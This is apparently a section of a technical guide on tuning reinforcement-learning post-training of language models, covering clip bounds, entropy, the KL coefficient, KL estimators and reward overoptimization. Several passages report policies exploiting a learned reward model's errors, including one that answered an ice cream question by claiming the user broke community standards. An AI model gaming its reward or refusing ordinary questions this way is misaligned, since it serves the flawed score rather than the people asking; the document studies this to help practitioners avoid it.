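The bounds have no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. They matter more as updates accumulate, or when an older copy of the policy generated the answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two and four updates per round on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. More updates made entropy fall faster with both settings at 0.2, but rise faster with ε_high at 0.28. The extra updates raised the training reward but added less than 1 point to average accuracy on mathematics tests.

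### Why unlikely tokens need a higher upper bound

With ε_high at 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.012 before its gradient stops. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper bound never affects it or any other token above about 0.83 (1/1.2). The bound mostly restrains unlikely tokens, which exploration depends on.

The effect of the clip range compounds over rounds. A token whose probability rises by the full 20% each round needs 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5, while one that rises by 28% needs 16. These figures are rough because a probability can move past the bound.

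The lower bound also acts mainly on unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the bound at 0.008, after its raw score drops by about 0.2, while a token with probability 0.9 reaches it at 0.72, after a drop of about 1.25. Increasing ε_low would therefore let training push unlikely tokens further down, which is a reason to widen only the upper side.

DAPO set the clip range to 0.2 below and 0.28 above. It added its changes one at a time, and raising the upper bound increased the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. Masking cut-off answers and filtering prompts each increased the score more.

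Two other studies isolate the effect of the upper bound. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics and changed only the clipping rule. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the upper bound. The last column gives the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 64 attempts (32 for Park and colleagues), often called coverage.

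| Study | Policy | ε_high | Average accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen | 1.7B | 0.2, then 0.28 | 17.5, then 18.1 | 49.7, then 55.3 |
| Liu and Chen | 4B | 0.2, then 0.28 | 34.5, then 36.5 | 59.4, then 69.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 7B | 0.2, then no bound | 38.0, then 38.2 | 53.5, then 58.5 |

Coverage rose far more than accuracy in all three comparisons, so a higher bound seems to preserve alternative solutions more than it improves the typical answer. Park and colleagues averaged three runs per setting, and their gain in coverage is 2.3 times its standard error, while Liu and Chen used one seed.

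The effect on accuracy can be larger. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems scored by unit tests. With ε_high at 0.2, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy stayed poor. At 0.28, entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly, and 0.32 did better still in preliminary runs. Returning to 0.2 late in training to let the policy settle helped slightly in mathematics but not overall.

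### How each bound moves entropy

Park and colleagues explain these results by separating the effect of clipping from the effect of the reward. They first assume random rewards, which favour no token on average. In a simplified model of training, the change in entropy at one position in the text is then roughly

$$\Delta H \approx c \left( q_{\text{low}} (S_{\text{low}} - H) - q_{\text{high}} (S_{\text{high}} - H) \right)$$

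Here c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate, and q_low is the probability that the next token is one that has fallen below the lower bound. S_low is the average surprise (negative log probability) of those tokens. q_high and S_high are the same quantities for tokens above the upper bound. The entropy H is the average surprise of all tokens. If the tokens outside the range are less likely than average, S_low − H and S_high − H are both positive, so the lower bound raises entropy and the upper bound lowers it.

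This result depends on the shape of the token distribution. Park and colleagues prove it for positions where one token has most of the probability, which is the usual case in a trained language model. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from a model with random weights, whose distribution is nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

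They also tested the prediction with a real optimizer and true rewards. They copied a model after its first AdamW update and made the second update with each bound switched on or off. The lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0006 and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. In Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, they observed that entropy falls under random rewards when both settings are 0.2, and this imbalance helps explain why.

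Jin and colleagues' experiments with true rewards agree on the direction.

| ε_low | ε_high | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | collapses |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | rises |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | collapses most severely |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | falls less than with 0.2 and 0.2 |
| no bound | no bound | falls, but stays higher than in every run except the one with 0.28 above |

The run without clipping also had the second-highest average accuracy on mathematics, so clipping was not essential with only a few updates per round. Removing only the lower bound is riskier, and in Park and colleagues' runs it reduced average accuracy from 38.0 to 35.6 and coverage from 53.5 to 50.2. DeepSeek-R1's clip range of 10 is close to no clipping, so the two effects on entropy may have partly cancelled there too. However, Tian and colleagues' policy collapsed when they combined a very wide range with 1,024 updates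 per round.

### Where a higher bound fails

Entropy collapse can be a sign that the upper bound is too low, but it can have other causes, so raising the bound may not stop it. In Park and colleagues' runs with true rewards, entropy fell even without an upper bound, because training moves probability away from wrong answers.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in its first run. Raising the upper clip bound delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A later version kept ε_high at 0.28 and also left out of each update the roughly 0.02% of tokens whose probability and advantage were most strongly linked, such as an already likely token with a large positive advantage. Entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750.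 These are one practitioner's individual runs, but they show why a few hundred stable steps are weak evidence that a clip range works.

Entropy can also rise out of control. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps and unit tests check the result. With DAPO's clip settings of 0.2 and 0.28, this happened to a 32-billion-parameter policy, while the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter policy at first collapsed.

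Numerical precision was a large part of the cause in the smaller model. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the importance ratio. For a token with a probability of 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values of the log-probability are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change the ratio by up to 3%. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounded ratios reached the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often, as if ε_high were smaller and ε_low larger. When they computed the ratios in full precision and trained in FP16, entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Setting ε_high to 0.28 in software that rounds these values may therefore have the opposite of the intended effect.

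Higher entropy doesn't always come with higher accuracy. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of the two settings. Entropy was strongly associated with coverage but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Jin and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between entropy and average accuracy on mathematics tests. On a programming test, which the training data did not cover, accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower (correlation −0.89).

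Petrenko and colleagues found that policies with more entropy throughout training ended with higher accuracy, especially on AppWorld, where the model had more to discover. Preserving entropy also helped when they trained a policy on a second task, as a policy whose entropy had collapsed on mathematics learned AppWorld much less well. Preserving entropy therefore matters more when the policy has to find new solutions or when another training stage will follow.

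### Bounds that adjust during training

The same bounds can make entropy collapse in one run and explode in another, so some methods adjust them automatically. Petrenko and colleagues' ADAPO keeps ε_low at 0.2 and starts ε_high at 0.28. After each round, it raises ε_high by 5% if entropy is lower than in the first round and reduces it by 5% if entropy is higher, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32. From its starting value, ε_high can reach the upper limit in three rounds and the lower limit in seven, so the controller reacts quickly but only within a narrow range. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO, which uses fixed bounds.

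*BAPO* (Xi, Guo et al., 2025) adjusts both bounds to balance the contributions of good and bad answers. In the paper's runs, tokens with negative advantages dominated the gradient, partly because the policy wrote longer answers to problems that were hard for it. Raising the upper bound lets more tokens with positive advantages contribute, and raising the lower bound excludes more tokens with negative advantages. For each update, BAPO starts with a range of 0.6 to 1.2. It raises the upper bound in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0, and the lower bound in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9. It stops when tokens with positive advantages supply 40% of the loss.

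| Policy | Test | Before RL | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

BAPO has the highest score in all four rows, but each lead over GRPO is small for a test of 30 problems, even with scores averaged over 16 answers per problem. It also beat GRPO and a fixed higher bound at every level of staleness Xi and colleagues tried. BAPO replaces two settings with seven, although they say they did not tune the seven finely.

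Another option is to avoid stale data. Petrenko and colleagues got their best AppWorld scores, 79% and 71% on its two test sets, with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. RLOO makes one update per round, so it needs no clipping, but training is slower because generation and updates have to wait for each other.

### The case without a limit

Standard clipping doesn't limit the gradient of a token with a negative advantage and a ratio above 1. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 5, the token contributes −5 to the objective. Its contribution and its gradient are both five times as large as when the policy sampled it. Liu and Chen found that only 0.2% of tokens in a GRPO run had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.

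They argue that GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO, because it penalizes the sound reasoning steps in a wrong answer as heavily as the mistakes. Their method, ABC-GRPO, stops the gradient for negative-advantage tokens whose ratio exceeds 1.2 and for positive-advantage tokens whose ratio falls below 0.8.

| Clipping rule, 4B policy | Average accuracy | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
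| GRPO with negative-advantage ratios capped at 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| ABC-GRPO, cap at 1.2 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |

The cap on negative-advantage tokens produced most of the gain. Adding it alone raised coverage to 67.2, while the other new bound alone raised it only to 61.9 and lowered accuracy.

The value of the cap on the ratio matters a great deal. In Liu and Chen's experiments, relaxing ABC-GRPO's cap from 1.2 to 1.3 let entropy collapse to 0.045, and tightening the bounds to 0.1 made training crash. A cap at 3 removed the extreme ratios but left accuracy and entropy almost unchanged, so ratios only slightly above the range seem to cause much of the damage. Liu and Chen instead blame a few tokens with extreme ratios and say that having a cap matters more than its value.

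ABC-GRPO beat DAPO's bounds by 1.8 points in accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.8 points in coverage. Raising ε_high to 0.28 is simpler and achieved most of the same benefit.

### CISPO, GSPO and the final level

A short comparison of clip ranges can mislead, because the range may affect a run's final performance as well as how fast it learns. Khatri and colleagues varied the upper clip bound, ε_high, in DAPO's loss on an 8-billion-parameter model. The fitted asymptote rose as they increased ε_high, then fell once ε_high passed the best range. They set ε_high to 0.26 when they compared DAPO with other recipes.

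They found two other losses less sensitive. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, keeps every token's gradient but limits its weight:

$$\min(\rho_t, \epsilon_{\max}) \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token whose ratio exceeds the cap still contributes to the gradient, but its weight is limited to the cap. Values of 4, 5 and 8 for ε_max gave nearly the same results. This is plausible if ratios as high as 4 are as rare as in Liu and Chen's run, because the cap would then hardly ever take effect. CISPO also limits the weight of high-ratio tokens with negative advantages, which GRPO leaves unclipped, but only at ratios of 4 or more.

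GSPO, from the team behind the Qwen models, clips the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. Its published settings are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1. Even with an upper setting of 0.0004, a 10,000-token answer can become about 55 times as likely before clipping stops it. Khatri and colleagues found that settings of this size did not work well, but values about ten times larger did, with little difference between 0.004 and 0.005. It therefore makes sense to search GSPO's range by factors of ten before making fine adjustments.

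GSPO had a more serious problem in Khatri and colleagues' runs, where performance several times dropped suddenly in the middle of training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter runs, but not for a much larger mixture-of-experts model, even after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a bug in their code and found none. They recommend CISPO, which was about as good as GSPO and more stable.

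The choice of loss mattered less once the rest of the recipe had been improved. In the baseline, CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO's loss. When Khatri and colleagues replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss in their final recipe, the asymptote stayed within the 0.02 margin of error. One possible reason is that the final recipe computes token probabilities more precisely. Numerical errors can push a ratio past DAPO's bound of about 1.26, but rarely past a cap of 4.

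### Setting the range

For GRPO with a verifiable reward and several updates per round, these tests support the usual starting point of 0.2 for the lower clip bound and 0.28 for the upper. It helps to log the share of tokens that each bound clips, separately for positive and negative advantages. If both shares are close to zero, changing the range will do little, and a fall in entropy must have another cause, such as the learning rate.

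If entropy drops early, held-out accuracy stalls and the upper bound clips many tokens, an ε_high of 0.32 is worth trying. If entropy keeps rising but accuracy does not, ε_high should be lowered towards 0.2. There is little reason to raise ε_low above 0.2, since loosening the lower bound alone reduced entropy or accuracy in every test. The comparison needs full-length runs and should measure coverage as well as accuracy, because the clip range had its clearest effect on coverage.

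The case for an upper bound of 0.28 is weaker with a learned reward. Park and colleagues' account of entropy does not depend on where the scores come from, so the bounds should move entropy in the same directions. But a higher upper bound lets the policy more quickly raise the probability of every unlikely token that scores well, including tokens that score well because of the reward model's errors. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2 all used 0.2 on both sides, with a KL penalty as a second limit on how much the policy changes. That setup remains the safer starting point until someone tests asymmetric bounds against human judgments.

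## Choosing the KL coefficient: fixed, adaptive or none

The clip range limits how far the policy moves within one round of sampling, but many small moves can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits the total because it measures drift from the same reference model throughout the run.

### The policy that β aims for

For any β above zero, a single policy maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

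$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the result, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares any other policy π with π*. Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over π's answers to a prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

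The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and one scores 1 point higher. The ideal policy then favours the higher-scoring answer by a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.72, and that answer gets 73% of the pair's probability. This is about how often labelers would prefer it, since a 1-point lead in a reward model's score also corresponds to a 73% preference rate. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the higher-scoring answer gets over 99.99%. Most runs use a β of 0.1 or less, so their ideal policy almost always writes the higher-scoring answer, even when labelers often disagree.

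The formula also shows how much extra reward offsets a low probability under the reference model. If one answer is a thousand times less likely than another under that model, the ideal policy gives them equal probability when the less likely answer scores β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, higher. That is 0.69 points at β = 0.1 and 0.07 points at β = 0.01.

Training runs can stop well short of the ideal policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI trained a small model on the output of a sentiment classifier and estimated the ideal policy's reward by sampling many continuations and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, as many as in the main experiments, the policy earned much less reward than the ideal policy with the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap. β therefore determines the ideal policy, while the learning rate and number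 of updates determine how close training gets to it. In a short run with a low learning rate, a small β may have almost no effect.

### Reward scale and normalization

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because 2r/β equals r/(β/2). Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, since Z cancels it.

The meaning of β depends on whether the pipeline normalizes rewards before or after subtracting the KL penalty. If it rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1 before subtracting the penalty, doubling the raw scores has no effect. β is then measured in standard deviations of the score, which makes it easier to reuse with another reward model. If the pipeline rescales after subtracting the penalty, the score and the penalty change by the same factor, so β still refers to the raw scores. Two pipelines can therefore both report "normalized rewards" and need different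 values of β.

GRPO normalizes each group separately, so the same β has a different strength for each prompt. Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation σ is roughly equivalent to keeping the raw scores and using a coefficient of βσ. With 0/1 rewards and a β of 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.02 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.0056 for one it solves once in 50 attempts. When every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages are zero and only the penalty contributes a gradient. The formula for π* with a single β therefore doesn't describe the policy that GRPO training optimizes toward.

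### Fixed values and why they disagree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports OpenAI's sweep of the KL coefficient β for InstructGPT. Labelers rated the resulting models, so the sweep is unusually direct evidence about choosing β when the reward is learned. Ratings were highest with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. The KL penalty was needed even though the runs also mixed in gradients from pretraining text.

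Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found in *SuperHF* that the best β was ten times as high. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and a learned reward, varied only β, and used a second reward model to score the answers from the end of each run.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

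In theory, a smaller β should lead to a higher reward because it constrains the policy less. Here the reward fell, which Mukobi and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The sweep therefore shows how strong a penalty this setup needed to train at all, but provides little evidence about where overoptimization begins.

The optimum of 0.2 is also uncertain. Each score is an average over 400 answers. If single answers vary by about 1.8 points, as in an evaluation of one of their RLHF models, the difference between 0.2 and 0.25 is less than twice its standard error, even before counting differences between runs. The other settings came from their best run, which used a β of 0.2, so the comparison favours that value. The drop in score when β is below 0.15 is much larger.

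In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against a learned reward. PPO got its highest win rate with β at 0.2, but at 0.01 it ended up producing gibberish. The formula for π* gives a likely reason. Suppose a gibberish answer of 50 tokens is less likely than a sensible one by 4 nats per token under the reference model, or 200 nats in total. To be equally probable under π*, it would need to score 40 points higher at β = 0.2 but only 2 points higher at β = 0.01, and a reward model could easily be wrong by 2 points.

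However, the safer value improved the models only slightly. The PPO models had win rates of 50.4% to 53.7% against their starting models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

Chegini and colleagues got better results by changing the reference model. They averaged the weights of two supervised models that differed only in their training seed, and measured drift from this average. With the new reference, a β of 0.01 no longer produced gibberish and gave the best win rate. But a high β made answers shrink towards zero length. Because this policy started some distance from its reference, it was penalized from the first step, and it could reduce the penalty by writing shorter answers, which have fewer tokens to penalize.

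The best values in these studies differ by a factor of 10 to 20, and differences in reward scale probably don't explain all of it. Mukobi and colleagues' β of 0.2 is equivalent to about 0.11 when scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. For InstructGPT's 0.02 to give an equally strong KL penalty, its scores would need a standard deviation of only about 0.18. With scores that close together, the reward model's predicted preference would be near 50% for most pairs of answers.

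Batch size probably also matters. InstructGPT used 64 rollouts per update, while Mukobi and colleagues used a batch size of 16 and Chegini and colleagues used 8. Small batches give noisy gradients, which push the policy in random directions, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference model. InstructGPT's pretraining text also limited drift, independently of β. The three studies also measured success differently, with human ratings, a reward model and an AI judge.

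A high β may therefore work best only because another hyperparameter is poorly set. If training is stable only with β above 0.1, a larger batch or a lower learning rate is worth trying before settling on such a strong penalty.

### Adjusting β to reach a target

A fixed β doesn't fix the amount of drift. In its 2019 experiments, OpenAI found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments it therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

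$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new β is 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the divergence were 6.3 nats, the error would be 0.05 and β would rise to only 0.1005.

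β changes by at most 2% per adjustment, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. OpenAI's style runs had about 1,950 rounds of sampling, so the starting value hardly mattered. With one adjustment per round, a run of 100 rounds can raise β at most about sevenfold, and a bad starting value could affect much of the training.

With an adaptive coefficient, the number to choose is a target KL divergence instead of β. Unlike β, the target doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it does depend on answer length. OpenAI used targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment, with continuations of 24 tokens, which allowed 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a target of 6 nats would allow only 0.006 nats per token. Choosing a target for a new task takes at least one pilot run, with people or a separate judge comparing checkpoints at different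 divergences.

Even in 2019, OpenAI used the adaptive controller only for the style tasks and kept the KL coefficient β fixed for summarization. InstructGPT used a fixed β of 0.02. Mukobi and colleagues started from a recipe that lowered β from 0.2 to 0.1 during training, but they kept it at 0.2 throughout.

Several drawbacks of the controller probably contributed to this return to fixed values. When drift is below the target, the controller keeps weakening the penalty, even if the policy would gain nothing useful by moving further. Changing β also changes the reward that PPO's value model has to predict, and it means that penalized rewards from different points in the run can't be compared. If answers grow longer during training, the same target allows less drift per token. The controller is still useful for comparing reward models or learning rates at equal drift.

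### Dropping the penalty

The case for β = 0 in reasoning models rests more on argument than on measurement. *DAPO* dropped the penalty because long reasoning takes the policy far from its starting point. None of the steps in its comparison with plain GRPO tests this change separately, so its gain on AIME 2024 is not evidence for removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, adopted this choice from DAPO, along with the filter for uninformative prompts and the token-level loss. The number of pipelines without a KL term therefore overstates how many dropped it independently.

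The formula for π* complicates DAPO's argument, because accuracy can rise a lot without a large penalty unless correct answers are extremely rare at the start. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability p. Of the policies that always solve it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. That divergence is −ln p, which is 4.6 nats if p is 1%. At β = 0.04, with the penalty in the reward, this subtracts 0.18 points while the success rate rises by 0.99. But actual training also changes wording and answer length, and the penalty applies to those changes too.

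A small β is also useful when the reward is exact, because the best policy under any positive β keeps the reference model's variety among answers that score equally. If β is zero, a policy that gives the same correct solution every time earns as much reward as one that varies its correct solutions.

Removing the KL penalty is safer when the reward comes from an exact checker than when it comes from a learned model. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the penalty was meant to keep entropy up, to keep the policy close to the text on which the reward model was accurate, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, which labelers had not been asked to judge. With an exact checker, the policy no longer has to stay close to familiar text, but the other purposes remain.

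With a learned reward, lowering β towards zero moves the ideal policy towards whichever of all possible texts scores highest, and the reward model has probably badly overrated that text. DAPO removes the KL penalty, but it also uses a rule-based reward because policies often exploit reward models, so one of the main reasons for the penalty no longer applies.

Mukobi and colleagues' method repeatedly trains the policy on whichever of 16 answers a reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty in the loss. Without the penalty, the policy got the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to many prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the user had violated community standards. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards were slightly lower, and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's.

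### Easy and hard problems

Whether a KL penalty helps may also depend on how often the policy succeeds. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide a sampling budget, Cheng and colleagues tested a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out token probabilities. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, 256 prompts per update with 16 answers each, and a pass-or-fail reward. Using both terms gave the highest reward on the easy set. On the hard set, they made training unstable, and the reward was higher without them. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems was also most stable without them.

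This happens partly because hard problems provide little gradient from the reward. If the policy solves a problem 3% of the time, 61% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and in those groups only the KL and entropy terms affect the update. Cheng and colleagues excluded these groups from both terms, which reduced the instability but did not remove it. Entropy could still explode when the policy found a rare correct answer.

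The entropy bonus is the more likely cause. On hard problems, the bonus alone could make entropy and answer length explode, while a KL penalty could delay or prevent this. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid an entropy bonus on hard problems, but only weak evidence against using a KL penalty alone.

### Keeping the penalty and resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping the KL penalty in long runs that use mostly verifiable rewards. DAPO's techniques and a higher sampling temperature slowed the fall in entropy, but a KL penalty worked better and made training more stable. In a long run, however, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy updates shrank. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same problem in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), where training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred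 steps.

The remedy is to replace the reference model periodically with a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Scaling Up RL* also clears the optimizer's running averages at each reset. Adam's first step after that is unusually large, so a short warmup after each reset is sensible.

Resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the overall KL constraint by a predictable amount. If the policy reaches its optimum before the first reset, the new reference is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Reaching the optimum in the second stage multiplies this by exp(r/β), which gives π_ref × exp(2r/β). After k such stages, the policy is the one that would be optimal with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one long run at 0.02.

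Methods with the same ideal policy can still give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference policy with other ways of loosening the KL penalty under a learned reward. One alternative kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the current stage, which gives the same ideal policy at each stage as resetting. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but did not match resets, and neither did a lower β from the start. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved reliable, while a lower β lets it move away in any direction.

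Training for more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between quality and drift, but required more compute. With a learned reward, the number of resets should be limited because each one lets the policy drift further. A reasonable rule is to reset only after a separate judge confirms that the current policy is better than the old reference.

### In the reward or in the loss

The penalty's gradient also depends on where the penalty enters the algorithm. PPO puts it in the reward, which changes the advantages of the sampled tokens, while GRPO puts it in the loss and differentiates it directly.

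Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible answer, so both methods estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. If u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the two most common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

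| Token | Policy | Reference | u | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| second | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.288 | 0.046 |
| average under the policy | | | | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Both averages equal the true divergence of 0.105. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples, so many implementations prefer it.

An estimator can have the right average and still produce the wrong gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived the gradients for both estimators in both positions. They then trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems whose answers could be checked exactly, using fresh rollouts for every update.

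| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | wrong | stable |

Including the K1 estimate of KL divergence in the loss does not penalize drift from the reference model. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so differentiating K1 leaves only the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Raising the coefficient β therefore adds noise without limiting drift. Shah and colleagues tested coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at every value except 0.1.

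Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. In the example above, the policy gives the second token a lower probability than the reference model does. K1 is negative there, so subtracting it raises the reward and pulls the probability back up. K3 is positive, so subtracting it lowers the reward even though the token has become too rare. If a token's K3 is large compared with the average, training makes the token rarer still and its K3 grows, which may explain the collapse.

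K3 in the loss pushes a token's log-probability in the right direction but with a distorted strength. By the survey's formula for GRPO's gradient, that strength is β(u − 1), whereas the token's own contribution to the correct gradient is β log u. The two nearly agree when u is close to 1 but differ greatly for large drifts. The table gives both in multiples of β, with negative numbers lowering the token's probability.

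| Token's probability compared with the reference | Correct strength | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times higher | −6.9 | −0.999 |
| 10 times higher | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| 10 times lower | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 times lower | 6.9 | 999 |

GRPO's penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference model, but does little to stop it from making unlikely tokens common. The downward pull on a token never exceeds β, however far its probability has risen. This weakness matters particularly with a learned reward, because the policy may learn to produce strange text that scores well.

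It also means the formula for π* doesn't apply exactly to GRPO, and you can't compare a β for K3 in the loss with a β for K1 in the reward, even after adjusting for answer length and normalization.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, configurations with correct gradients also produced models that did better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. This is a good reason to use K1 in the reward when each round has one update. When rollouts are stale, none of the four configurations has a correct gradient, but a KL penalty could still stabilize training.

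### Setting β

For PPO with a learned reward, a practical start is to rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's answers, put K1 in the reward and test β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. This range includes the best values from all three sweeps above, as far as their reward scales can be compared. The choice of β should be based on human ratings or a separate judge. If the results for two values differ by no more than the noise, the higher value is safer.

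For GRPO with an exact check, β = 0 is a reasonable first setting. Running the reference model on a few hundred answers now and then is still worthwhile, since a sudden rise in KL divergence can reveal a problem before accuracy falls. If entropy collapses despite a suitable clip range, or if scores on unrelated tests decline, a β of 0.001 is a cautious next step. If the penalty later stalls the run, resetting the reference model is worth trying.

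The KL coefficient β needs its own sweep when GRPO uses a learned reward. Group normalization magnifies small differences in score, and the usual K3 penalty only weakly discourages new text that the reward model overrates. Moving the penalty into the reward as K1, before group normalization, fixes the second problem but makes β depend on the scale of the scores again.

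## Tuning against reward overoptimization and lost abilities

Ranking the runs in a sweep by a learned reward can select the run that best exploited the reward model's errors, even when every run is stable and the differences are much larger than the noise. Extra seeds don't help, because runs with different seeds can all exploit the same error. Choosing settings therefore requires a second measure of quality and tests of abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

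### Gold-reward experiments

Asking people to rate every checkpoint of every run is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they used to label the better of two answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they used PPO to train a policy against a small model and scored the policy's answers with both models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

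This curve fits the gain in gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the curve has the same shape around it for any positive a and b.

| KL as a multiple of its value at the peak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

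Stopping too early therefore does less damage than stopping too late by the same factor.

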